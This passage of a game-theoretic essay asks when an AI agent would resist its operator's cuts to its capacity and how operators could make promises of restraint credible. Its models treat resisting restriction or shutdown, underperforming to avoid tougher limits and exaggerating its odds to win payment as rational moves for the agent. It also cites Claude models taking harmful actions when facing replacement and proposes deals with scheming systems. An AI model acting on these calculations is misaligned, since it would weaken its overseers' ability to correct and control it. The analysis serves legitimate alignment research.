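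All these models also treat each side as one decision-maker. Goldstein replies that his analysis covers a single powerful system, a swarm of copies or a loose union of different systems, because the game's structure matters more than the players'. His reply seems too hasty. Suppose ten copies of an agent share its capacity equally, and any one of them could resist for all of them. With the numbers from the lower row of the two-round table, the copy that resisted would gain a tenth of 1.52, or about 0.15, but bear the full 0.2 loss from resisting. No copy would resist, although a unified agent would.

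Divisions within one side can also make a fight more likely. In Powell's model, two factions share a state, and winning a war strengthens the ruling faction's hold on power. Suppose the operator is a company with two departments. The one in charge gets 0.8 of whatever the company gains, and the other gets 0.2. The department in charge has a 0.5 chance of staying in charge after a settlement and a 0.9 chance after a successful fight. The company wins fights with probability 0.6, and a fight destroys a tenth of the value. A unified company would settle for any share above 0.54, and the agent would concede up to 0.64. But the department in charge expects about 0.4 for itself from a fight and only half of any settlement. It therefore holds out for a share of about 0.8, which is more than the agent would concede, so no agreement is possible.

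The broadest objection is that early resistance depends on what the agent cares about. Resisting early makes the agent worse off now in exchange for more capacity later, so it appeals only to an agent that values the future enough. In the lower row of the table, the agent resists if its discount factor is above two thirds and accepts if it is below. An agent that cares only about the present round never resists early, whatever cuts it expects later. Even a patient agent may have little reason to resist if it cares about a result but not about producing it itself. If the operator removed its capacity and gave the same task to another system with the same objective, the agent would lose little of what it was working for. Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on the replacement having different goals.

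## Why an operator's promise to stop is hard to believe

An agent may fight a cut that it would accept if it could hold the operator to its promise to stop there. The promise is hard to believe because the operator makes it while it still needs the agent to accept the cut, but has to keep it after the agent has accepted. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that a plan that is best when made is no longer the one the planner wants to follow when the time comes.

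### The best plan and the plan the operator follows

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the standard account in a paper about economic policy. They call a policy consistent if the policymaker makes the best decision in each period, given everything that has already happened, and will choose in the same way later. Such a policy may not be the best plan, because people act today on what they expect the policymaker to do tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the policymaker can no longer change how people acted, so it ignores how their expectations of its choice influenced them. In a two-period case, Kydland and Prescott show that the consistent policy is the best plan only if the second decision has no influence on people's earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour makes no difference to the policymaker's goal.

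Patents are one of their examples. A government wants inventors to expect protection so that they will do the work. Once an invention exists, society would gain more by letting everyone use it immediately. A government that always did what was best at the moment would never grant protection, and inventors who foresaw this would invent less. An agent deciding whether to accept a cut is in the same position as the inventor.

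The problem arises even when the operator acts in good faith and plans ahead. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account, but nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how its choices affect behaviour today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a conflict of interest. When an operator and an agent have different goals, this problem adds to the ordinary reasons for distrust.

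A policymaker that remains free to change its plans can end up worse off by its own standards. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, unemployment falls below its usual rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. The government is therefore tempted to create more inflation than it announced, people learn to expect this, and the country ends up with high inflation and unemployment no lower than usual. Similarly, the operator in the three-round game gained 3 instead of 4 because it was free to cut in round 2.

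### A promise of dates and a promise to stop

An operator might promise to follow a schedule of cuts or to make no more cuts after the current one. It can break the schedule by cutting early, cutting more than it announced, or cutting again after the last date. It can break a promise to stop only by making another cut, but that promise has no end date.

Suppose the operator in the three-round game has promised "cut, hold, cut" and the agent has accepted the first cut. From then on, keeping the promise is worth 3 to the operator, and cutting in round 2 is worth 5. If the operator had instead promised to stop after the first cut, keeping the promise would be worth only 2, so it would be more tempted to cut again. Even if it held in round 2, it would be tempted again in round 3, when another cut is worth 2 and holding is worth 1. The "cut, hold, cut" schedule already includes that last cut,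 so the operator can make it without breaking its promise.

The gap widens over longer periods. Suppose each month brings a 2 per cent chance of something that makes the operator break its word. A six-month schedule then has about an 89 per cent chance of being kept to the end, while a promise to stop has only about a 30 per cent chance of lasting five years. An agent with six months of work left may be satisfied with either promise. A patient agent with no fixed end to its run has more to lose if the operator breaks its word in later years, and could reasonably doubt even an operator that is sincere today.

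### What acceptance changes

After the agent accepts one cut, the operator usually risks less by imposing another, because the agent is less likely to win a fight. In the three-round game, the operator's expected payoff from a fight rises from −2.4 before the first cut to 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 after it. In Fearon's model of territory, the exception is an agent whose odds of winning fall more slowly than its capacity.

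The operator also learns something about the agent when the agent accepts a restriction. Economists studied this problem in planned economies, where a planner sets targets for a firm without knowing what the firm can do. A firm that produces a lot shows that it could have met a tougher target. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses a planner that cannot commit to how it will revise the targets. Firms then produce less than they could to avoid tougher targets later, which is called the *ratchet effect*. An agent that finishes its work on half of its computing budget, or gives up a large share of its capacity without resisting, gives the same kind of information to an operator that wants the computers for something else.

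A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Each round is now a separate contest, so a fight settles only that round. Some agents lose 5 on average by resisting and would accept any cut up to 5 in a single round. Others lose only 2 and would accept a cut up to 2. The operator cannot tell which kind it faces. If an agent accepts a first cut larger than 2, it must be the more tolerant kind, so the operator takes 5 in the next round. If it resists, the operator assumes it is the less tolerant kind and takes only 2.

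With a discount factor of 0.9, the tolerant agent loses y + 0.9 × 5 if it accepts a first cut of size y, and 5 + 0.9 × 2 if it resists. It therefore accepts only if y is at most 2.3, although it would accept a cut of up to 5 if there were no second round. With a third round, the limit falls below zero. The tolerant agent then refuses every cut large enough to distinguish it from the other kind of agent, and the operator learns nothing.

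Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove a stronger result with only two periods. Whatever terms the employer offers in the first period, employees of different ability never all reveal their ability, and many of them behave alike. In the journal version, Tirole and Laffont (1988) let the employee quit in the second period if the new terms are unattractive. An AI agent usually cannot quit, so their theorem does not apply directly, although resisting has a similar effect to quitting in the small example. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, extend the problem to a relationship that may never end. When both sides are extremely patient and the employer thinks a worker is probably not very productive, the employer offers everyone the same contract and never learns which workers are more productive.

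An operator will keep cutting an agent's capacity only if further cuts are useful to it. An operator that restricts the agent because it fears resistance might instead be reassured by quiet acceptance and restore some capacity. The agent would then have a reason to accept more restrictions than it otherwise would.

### New evidence and new decision-makers

An operator can have good reasons to break a promise. After an AI model gained internet access it was not supposed to have, OpenAI tested the security of its training environments in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the tests found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI tightened its network restrictions in response. If it had promised its agents beforehand not to restrict them further, it would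 have had to choose between keeping that promise and closing a known security gap.

The agent loses as much from a cut made for a good reason as from any other. In the three-round game, it accepts the first cut only if it is at least 70 per cent sure that the operator will hold in round 2. Suppose an honest operator would cut again only on real evidence of danger, but expects to find such evidence 35 per cent of the time. The agent resists this operator just as it would resist one that breaks its word 35 per cent of the time for no reason. Convincing the agent of the operator's honesty would not help unless the agent also thought that danger was unlikely to turn up.

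The people who made the promise may also leave. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect, before the new government has done anything. Companies also change owners. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which gave the company new owners who had no part in its earlier policies. New owners could want fewer restrictions, since restrictions often cost money, but an agent cannot count on that.

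A government can also override the operator's decision. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that regulators should be able to block a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Under such a law, an operator could promise only that it would make no further cuts itself, because regulators could still impose them.

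### When the promise might be a test

Developers study AI systems by putting them in invented situations, which can include promises that no one intends to keep. An agent told that it will lose one tool and nothing more may not know whether the promise is real or only a test of how it responds. The agent then has reason to doubt the promise even if the operator has never broken a real one.

The possibility of a test can make an agent less likely to resist. Suppose that in the three-round game the agent gives the operator an even chance of keeping to "cut, hold, cut". Accepting is worth 4 and resisting is worth 4.4, so an agent that is certain the situation is real resists. Now let t be the probability that the situation is a test, in which the promise is void and resistance always fails. Accepting is then worth 4(1 − t) + 3t, and resisting is worth 4.4(1 − t) − t, so the agent accepts once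 t is above about 9 per cent. Without a promise, the threshold is about 26 per cent.

When an agent suspects a test, the promise is worth less to it, but the value of resisting falls by more, so the agent has more reason to accept. The operator then learns less from the test, because an agent that accepts for this reason has not shown what it would do if it were sure the situation was real. An operator that often makes false promises in tests also gives its agents less reason to believe a real one.

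### The case for discretion

Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that a policymaker can do better by binding itself to a rule than by keeping its discretion. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that the case for rules had until then faced an apparently decisive objection, which was that a central bank with full discretion could simply adopt any good policy a rule prescribed. Kydland and Prescott's argument overcomes this objection only where expectations affect behaviour. If an agent has almost no chance of resisting successfully, or doesn't look ahead, its expectations change nothing for the operator, who would then give up the freedom to choose and gain nothing by binding itself.

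Committing in advance may put operators at a serious disadvantage, because they are still learning what their systems can do. The earlier trial at one fifth of an agent's capacity was worth 0.9 only because the operator could decide afterwards whether to restore the agent's capacity or shut it down. An operator that had to fix the second round's capacity in advance could do no better than an immediate shutdown, which is worth 0. Discretion can also benefit the agent, because a rigid schedule obliges the operator to make the later cuts even if the agent has meanwhile proved safe.

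Kydland and Prescott favor rules even when policymakers understand the economy poorly. In some of their simulations, repeated attempts to fine-tune tax incentives made the economy less stable, so they recommend simple, steady policies until economists have a better theory. That advice is hard to apply to a possibly dangerous AI agent. Steady taxes are a fairly safe default, but a promise to leave the agent's capacity alone lets any danger continue while the operator learns. If an operator knows little about its agent, keeping the power to cut that capacity is probably more cautious.

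### A rule for when to bind

These considerations fit into one inequality, worked out here. Let A be what the operator would get if the agent accepted the present cut and the operator remained free to cut again. Without a promise, the threat of resistance reduces this by R, either because a fight breaks out or because the operator delays the cut to avoid one. With a binding promise, the agent accepts. But a further cut becomes necessary with probability q, and being unable to make it loses the operator D. The operator gets A − R if it keeps its discretion and A − qD if it binds itself, so binding is better when

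R > qD.

Binding is better for the operator only if the loss from the resistance it prevents is greater than the chance of needing a further cut times the loss from being unable to make it. The three-round game is an extreme case, because the operator always wants the further cut. There A is 6, R is 3, q is 1 and D is 2, so the operator gets 3 from discretion and 4 from binding, as before.

Suppose that preventing resistance is worth 6 and that being unable to make a necessary cut would lose the operator 100. Binding is then worthwhile if the chance of needing that cut is below 6 per cent. If the promise only halves the expected loss from resistance, R is 3 and the limit falls to 3 per cent. If R is 6 but the loss could reach 10,000, because the agent might do serious harm, the limit is 0.06 per cent, so an operator would have to be unusually confident to promise such an agent that it will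 never be cut again.

A narrower promise is easier to justify. The operator could promise to leave the agent's computing budget alone while keeping the right to close its network access. If the operator could lose at most 20 from too large a budget, a binding promise is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing to cut the budget is no more than 30 per cent. However, the agent gains less from a narrower promise, which will prevent resistance only if it protects the capacity the agent would have fought to keep.

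### Adding an escape clause

An *escape clause* lets the operator break the promise under stated conditions. Kydland and Prescott allow for one when they suggest making policy rules slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. With the clause, the operator gives up less by binding itself because it can still respond to danger, but the agent also knows that another cut may come.

Suppose the operator needs a further cut with probability 0.10, with D = 100 and R = 6 as before. A promise without exceptions has an expected loss of 10 and is not worth making. A clause that lets the operator cut in nine out of ten cases of real need reduces the expected loss from the cuts it still cannot make to 0.10 × 0.10 × 100 = 1. But the operator may also use the clause when there is no need, by mistake or as a pretext. Assume, as in the three-round game, that the agent resists if it puts the chance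 of a further cut above 30 per cent. The table ignores any benefit the operator gets from unnecessary cuts.

| Arrangement | Loss from cuts the operator cannot make | Chance of a further cut, in the agent's estimate | Loss from resistance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | above 30% | 6 | 6 |
| Promise without exceptions | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Clause, used without need 10% of the time | 1 | 18% | 0 | 1 |
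| Clause, used without need 30% of the time | 1 | 36% | 6 | 7 |

The clause can make a promise worthwhile when it otherwise would not be worth making. It stops working when the agent thinks the operator would use it unnecessarily more than about 23 per cent of the time. The agent then resists, which the operator hoped to prevent, and the operator has also given up some of its freedom.

An operator that never abuses the clause can still fail to persuade the agent. If the operator needed a further cut 35 per cent of the time, honest use of the clause would lead to a cut in 31.5 per cent of cases (0.9 × 35), which is enough to make the agent resist. A broad clause is therefore most useful to an operator that rarely needs it. The choice of who decides whether the conditions hold matters as much as the wording, because the agent's estimate of misuse depends on what the decider stands to gain.

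### What developers have promised, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently promised the public that they would restrict their AI systems or their own development of them. In the game, the operator instead promises an AI agent to stop restricting it.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the implied pledge to pause. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defended the change by arguing that less careful developers would take the lead if it paused alone. It also said that the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous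 level, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A promise to stop restricting an agent unless danger appeared would create the opposite incentive, because an operator that wanted to restrict the agent further would gain by finding danger.

The pledge had an escape clause from the start, and Anthropic widened it before dropping the pledge. Williams and Freund report that the original clause applied to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, the clause applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By the reasoning in the table, a clause that is easier to trigger makes a promise less believable. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

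Others had taken the pledge more seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company could always revise the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one critic objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, though a reply questioned how many cases there were. If the second critic is right, those people, like the inventor, acted on a promise before the other side had to keep it.

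The episode is good evidence that a company's own policy document does not bind it. It is weaker evidence about a promise to an agent, because the competition that discouraged Anthropic from pausing would also discourage an operator from taking useful capacity away from a working agent. Commercial pressure might therefore help an operator keep a promise to stop cutting its capacity, at least until an incident made the agent look dangerous.

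Developers do keep some public promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, and achieved this on 6 October 2026. But Anthropic wanted the method throughout, so it had no reason to abandon the goal. Meeting the deadline is better evidence that the company can plan than that it would keep a promise that had become inconvenient.

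Dropping the pledge also did not prevent Anthropic from holding back. In November 2026, nine months later, it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

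When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, it set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause was replaced by a narrower restriction, under which training takes place without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would look like. Because OpenAI set no schedule, it cannot break one, but an agent waiting for its access to return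 would have neither a date nor a test to rely on.

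## Ways to make a promise of restraint believable

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* classifies commitments as unilateral or multilateral, and as conditional or unconditional. An operator's promise to stop after one cut is unilateral and unconditional, while a promise to stop as long as the agent passes its tests is conditional. The paper lists four devices for making commitments: reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. Reputation and contracts are soft devices, hardware can be a hard one, and delegation can be either, depending on whether the operator can take the decision back.

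### A reputation for stopping

The operator could not earn trust under strict backward induction, because every agent knew exactly what the operator wanted. Two 1982 papers, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, relax that assumption for Selten's chain store. In both, competitors see a small chance that the chain prefers a price war to sharing the market. Even a chain without that preference then has a reason to fight early entrants, because sharing the market once would reveal its real preference and encourage others to enter.

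With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks a price war is at least 50% likely. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, competitors stay out if they think it likely enough that the chain likes price wars, and the probability required halves with each additional town. With ten towns left, it is about one in a thousand.

An operator could build a reputation for restraint in the same way. Suppose that in the three-round game it says it will make one cut and then stop, and the agent thinks this is true with probability μ. Accepting the first cut is worth 6 to the agent if the operator stops and 3 if it goes on cutting. Resisting is worth 4.4, so the agent accepts when

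6μ + 3(1 − μ) ≥ 4.4,

which requires μ to be at least about 0.47. The threshold for the schedule "cut, hold, cut" was 0.7, because that schedule leaves the agent only 5 even if the operator keeps to it.

The announcement itself cannot raise μ, because sincere and insincere operators would both make it. If only sincere operators made it, the agent would believe it, and an operator that meant to continue would then gain 6 by making it too, instead of the 3 it gets by waiting. Once the agent has accepted the first cut, the insincere operator makes the second, since the agent will not resist it.

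It has a reason to keep up the act for longer if other agents are watching. Suppose, as in the earlier variant with a harmful third unit, that leaving the agent all 3 units in round 1 causes the operator an extra loss of 2. Waiting is then worth 1 to an operator that wants everything, stopping after one accepted cut is worth 3, and cutting in all three rounds is worth 6. (Without the extra loss, waiting would also be worth 3, and a reputation for stopping would bring the operator nothing.)

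If this operator restricts two agents in turn, it gets 6 and then 1 by betraying the first, or 3 and then 6 if it keeps its word to the first and the second accepts as a result. So it imitates a sincere operator until it reaches the last agent. Knowing this, the first agent may accept even if it thinks the operator is probably insincere. The table applies Kreps and Wilson's method to this game, assuming that a sincere operator always makes one cut and stops, and that each agent sees how the operator treated the earlier ones.

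| Agents in the series | Lowest starting μ at which the first agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.05% |

With twenty agents and a starting μ of 1 per cent, even an insincere operator keeps its promise to each of the first thirteen. From the fifteenth onwards, it breaks its promise more often than not. A long record of kept promises is therefore good evidence about the next promise only while the operator still has many agents to restrict.

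The agents in the series need not be the same system, so an operator's reputation could in principle carry over from one generation of models to the next. But the record has to reach a new model, and the model's developer controls much of the information it receives. Suppose μ starts at 0.3, and an insincere operator would certainly have broken an earlier promise but would have hidden the breach half the time. A clean record then raises μ only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35) = 0.46, just short of the threshold. If the operator could not hide a breach, the same record would raise μ to 1. Independent reporting that reaches a model's training data may therefore help an honest operator more than the operator's own account of its conduct.

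A good record can also lose its relevance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "power shift problem" in which a state's behavior while others can constrain it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they cannot. An operator's position changes in a similar way when the agent's odds fall.

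Their "type shift problem" is that the people in charge may be replaced, or may change their aims as more power comes within reach. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the present managers would stop after one cut, but only 10 per cent sure that their successors would. If it sees a 60 per cent chance that the successors will take over before round 2, then μ, the probability it assigns to there being no second cut, is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the agent resists.

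### Costs that an insincere operator would avoid

An operator can also put something at stake. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal, a scheme they take from Quek's work on international relations. The examples for an operator are new.

| Kind of cost | When the operator pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for an outside review of its plan |
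| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Paying an auditor every year |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Losing customers who relied on a public statement |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

Spending money on the first two does not prove good faith, because an insincere operator is willing to spend more. In the example with the harmful third unit, an operator that wants everything raises its payoff from 1 to 6 by getting the first cut accepted, so it would pay up to 5. An operator that wants only one unit would get 0 by waiting and 3 if the agent trusted it, so it would pay at most 3. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about states. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, so it will pay whatever a restrained state would pay and wait.

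A penalty for breaking the promise works better because it changes what the operator will later want to do. After the first cut, continuing is worth 5 to the operator and stopping is worth 2, so any penalty above 3 makes the promise binding. The penalty has to grow with the value of the capacity it protects. If that capacity became ten times as valuable, the penalty would have to exceed 30. Public disapproval may be too weak a penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. An AI company's customers may care even less about a promise to software.

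A deposit with a third party does not rely on disapproval, but the parties have to agree on when the operator gets it back. Patell and Guest warn that a state could wait for its money and then attack. In the three-round game, a temporary deposit would be enough. If a third party kept slightly more than 2 until the end of round 2, the operator would hold in that round and cut again in round 3. The agent would accept the first cut because this schedule is worth 5 to it.

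Patell and Guest also worry that a state strong enough to break its promise could take the deposit back by force. They suggest placing computer chips in another country, where the owner could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A company is unlikely to raid the institution holding its deposit. For an operator, the harder problem may be how the third party would learn of a breach, since the agent might have lost network access by then and be unable to report it.

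### Locks and outside deciders

A hard commitment device makes further restriction impossible, or at least impossible for the operator alone. Patell and Guest call such measures *foreclosure guarantees*. An operator could use hardware that prevents anyone from revoking a permission before a certain date, or give another organisation one of two keys needed to revoke it. The locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent. Those locks constrain individuals, as Patell and Guest note, but leave the military as a whole free to use the weapons.

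The agent has to know that the lock works and that the operator has no way around it. Checking that the lock works is hard if everything the agent sees passes through the operator's systems. Ruling out a way around it is harder, because an operator who locks one permission still controls the servers and the power supply. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty between states, where a rival would need to verify that the AI systems it knows about cannot be used against it and that no secret ones exist.

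An operator could delegate part of the decision on a second cut by requiring an outside body's consent, much as Patell and Guest propose giving Congress a larger role before the United States launches a first strike. The agent would then need to trust that body, which is easier if the body has no use for the capacity in question. The rule also has to cover everything that matters to the agent. One bill that Patell and Guest discuss defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation lasting more than a week, so a rapid strike with AI-derived weapons might fall outside it. Similarly, an operator that needed consent to revoke a permission could leave the permission in place and slow the agent down until it was useless.

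A guarantee for one agent may not protect its successor. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee. They warn that this could weaken developers' ability to change a system's goals, an ability that many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. An operator that reassured its agents this way would give up part of their corrigibility.

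### Contracts and legal rights

Besides contract and property rights, Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to sue for harm. They consider a bare right against shutdown less credible because it would help the AI only by making humans worse off, so humans would have a continuing reason to withdraw it. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual peace gives each side 3,000 and mutual attack gives each 1,000. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and the opponent gets nothing.

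Suppose a basic legal right forced humans to leave an obedient AI with 1,500 of that 5,000. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would still prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they get from leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack brought only 3,999, however, no transfer would work, because humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000.

Trade is more stable because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein assume that each exchange brings each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. They ignore discounting and say that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But with a discount factor of 0.999 per exchange, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, so no number of exchanges would be enough. The factor has to be above 0.9994, which is plausible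 if the two sides trade every few minutes but unlikely if they trade once a year.

Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that trade does not eliminate the violent outcome, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still its best choice. Their argument also depends on humans continuing to have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last for some time even if AI systems become better than people at every task, because a system short of computing power might still pay people to do work that would otherwise use that power.

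A contract could also cover the operator's promise directly. Salib and Goldstein point out that no court could enforce an agreement between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, since there might be nobody left to sue. But a court would still exist after an operator broke a promise to stop after one cut. In the three-round game, damages above 3 would deter the operator. The agent would need property rights to keep the money, and someone to bring the claim if the cut had removed its access. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI system cannot currently make an enforceable contract, and that its owner is legally free to break any promise to it.

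Legislators could repeal these rights, although they would have less reason to do so while people were benefiting from trade. More seriously, an agent with money could buy computing power elsewhere and improve its odds of resisting successfully while the operator was bound. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a duty on an AI not to improve its own capabilities without human oversight. They would not grant AI systems rights to reproduce or to comprehensive privacy. They also argue that an AI with something to lose is easier to deter.

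### Paying the agent to accept

An operator could keep its freedom to cut and compensate the agent for what it loses. In the three-round game, an agent that expects three cuts gets 3 by accepting and 4.4 by resisting, so a payment of 1.4 would persuade it to accept. If the payment costs the operator 1.4, the operator ends with 6 − 1.4 = 4.6, more than the 4 it gets from its best binding schedule. The operator does better because money, unlike units of capacity, can make up the exact difference.

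The best time to pay the agent is when it accepts the first cut, since it will then accept the other two without further payment. An agent paid before the first cut can keep the payment and resist anyway. If the payment is due after the third cut, the agent can no longer resist and the operator can refuse to pay. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly recommends starting with deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term, so that the deals don't depend on a long-term human promise.

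The payment has to be at least 2.33 instead of 1.4 if the agent receives it even after resisting and losing, because resisting is then less risky.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) offer something close to unconditional compensation. Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, but it doesn't promise to act on them. Its reasons include research, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety. In tests, some Claude models facing replacement had taken harmful actions when they had no other recourse.

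Anthropic has little temptation to break its promise to preserve model weights because the promise is easy to keep. The company calls it a small and low-cost first step. However, no outside body enforces the promise, and a model cannot check that its weights are still in storage. Stored weights are also valuable only to an agent that cares about running again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi praises the commitments for going beyond those of other AI developers, but adds that practical ways to keep past models accessible are still missing.

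In 2026 Anthropic went further for one model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January but kept it available to paying users. In its retirement interview, the model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a place to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic says it is not committing to do the same for every model. The episode is evidence that the company will sometimes act on a model's preferences when it gives up little by doing so.

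Anthropic also publishes dates before which it does not expect to retire its current models. Its *Model deprecations* page records that it notified developers on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be retired on 30 November. The page, which is meant for developers, describes the dates as tentative. An operator could make a similar but firm promise to an agent, guaranteeing its capacity for a minimum period while keeping the option to cut it later.

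Some researchers propose explicit deals with *schemers*, AI systems that secretly work against their developers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and two co-authors, proposes paying such systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate, according to Buck's (2025) summary in *Linkpost*. Systems powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, but weaker ones may have no better option.

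The three-round game gives a similar result. If the agent's chance of success with 3 units were 0.3 instead of 0.6, resisting would be worth only 1.7, and the agent would accept all three cuts without payment. The operator would therefore be paying a weak agent mainly for information, which the operator might need before a stronger agent arrives.

The agent has to believe an offer before it can accept a deal. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden argues that this is difficult because humans have so much control over what AI systems see. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that a system may take the offer for a test and may also suspect that someone has manipulated its judgement. As a remedy, Finnveden proposes that each company publish a policy on when it intends to be honest with its models.

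Such a policy could still allow tests with invented situations. *Being honest with AIs* suggests telling a model that some of what it has seen is false without saying which parts. The tests would keep most of their value, and the company could reserve a separate form of communication for genuine offers.

One proposal in the LessWrong discussion of *Being honest with AIs* is for a company to make a promise to its AI systems. If it later learned that a system had acted against its own interests for human benefit, the company would try to share enough of the gains that the system did not regret its choice. The risk to the company's reputation would help enforce the promise, though one commenter argues that large stakes require an enforceable contract. The compensation would probably need a limit, because a company could not repay an AI system for giving up a large chance of taking over the world.

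### Rewarding threats and tying the operator's hands

An operator that pays agents not to resist has to pay the most dangerous ones the most. In the three-round game, an agent whose odds of resisting successfully are 0.4 accepts all three cuts without payment, while an agent with odds of 0.6 needs a payment of 1.4 and one with odds of 0.8 needs 3.2. An agent could therefore gain by improving its odds or by making them look better than they are.

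Patell and Guest face a similar objection about concessions to hostile states. They answer that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, which would suffer greatly even in a war it won, and that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. This is a good reason to make one concession, but it does not remove the other side's incentive to become more threatening before the next one. An operator can weaken that incentive by offering every agent the same terms, as Anthropic does with preserved weights. It will then concede more than it needs to when agents would have accepted anyway, and the standard terms may not satisfy the strongest agents.

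The other objection is that a promise may prevent a cut just when the agent has become dangerous. A promise about what happens *after* a cut avoids this problem, because an operator that has agreed to store an agent's weights, or to review a cut within a month, can still make the cut immediately. The operator gives up very little, so by the earlier rule (bind when R exceeds qD) the promise is worthwhile even if it prevents only a little resistance.

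Alternatively, the operator could rule out further partial cuts but keep the power to shut the agent down. In the three-round game, this still gives the agent some protection. An operator that has made one cut is tempted by a second mainly because the agent would not resist it. The agent would resist a shutdown in round 2, since resisting is worth 0.8 and a shutdown leaves it with nothing. The operator would then expect 1.2, compared with 2 from leaving the agent alone, so it has no reason to shut the agent down unless there is a real danger. Knowing this, the agent accepts the first cut as long as it puts the chance of such a danger at no more than one half.

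If a danger appears, the agent resists shutdown and has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. The operator could prevent this by guaranteeing something worth 0.8 to an agent that doesn't resist, such as a later return to service. If the guarantee lowers the operator's payoff by 0.8, an uncontested shutdown is worth 5.2 to the operator, and it is again tempted to shut down a harmless agent. Its promise of restraint then holds only if it would lose enough by breaking it, which in this example means the running agent's work must be worth more than 1.6 per round to the operator.

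## How an unpredictable operator changes the incentive to act first

Some operators may prefer to make no promise, since an agent that does not know when a cut will come cannot prepare for the date. The agent may also be unsure how large the cut will be, whether more will follow, or whether its own conduct makes any difference. These uncertainties affect its incentives in different ways. An agent that is unsure whether more cuts will follow is more willing to resist the present one, as in the three-round game, where it accepted only if it was at least 70 per cent sure that the operator would hold.

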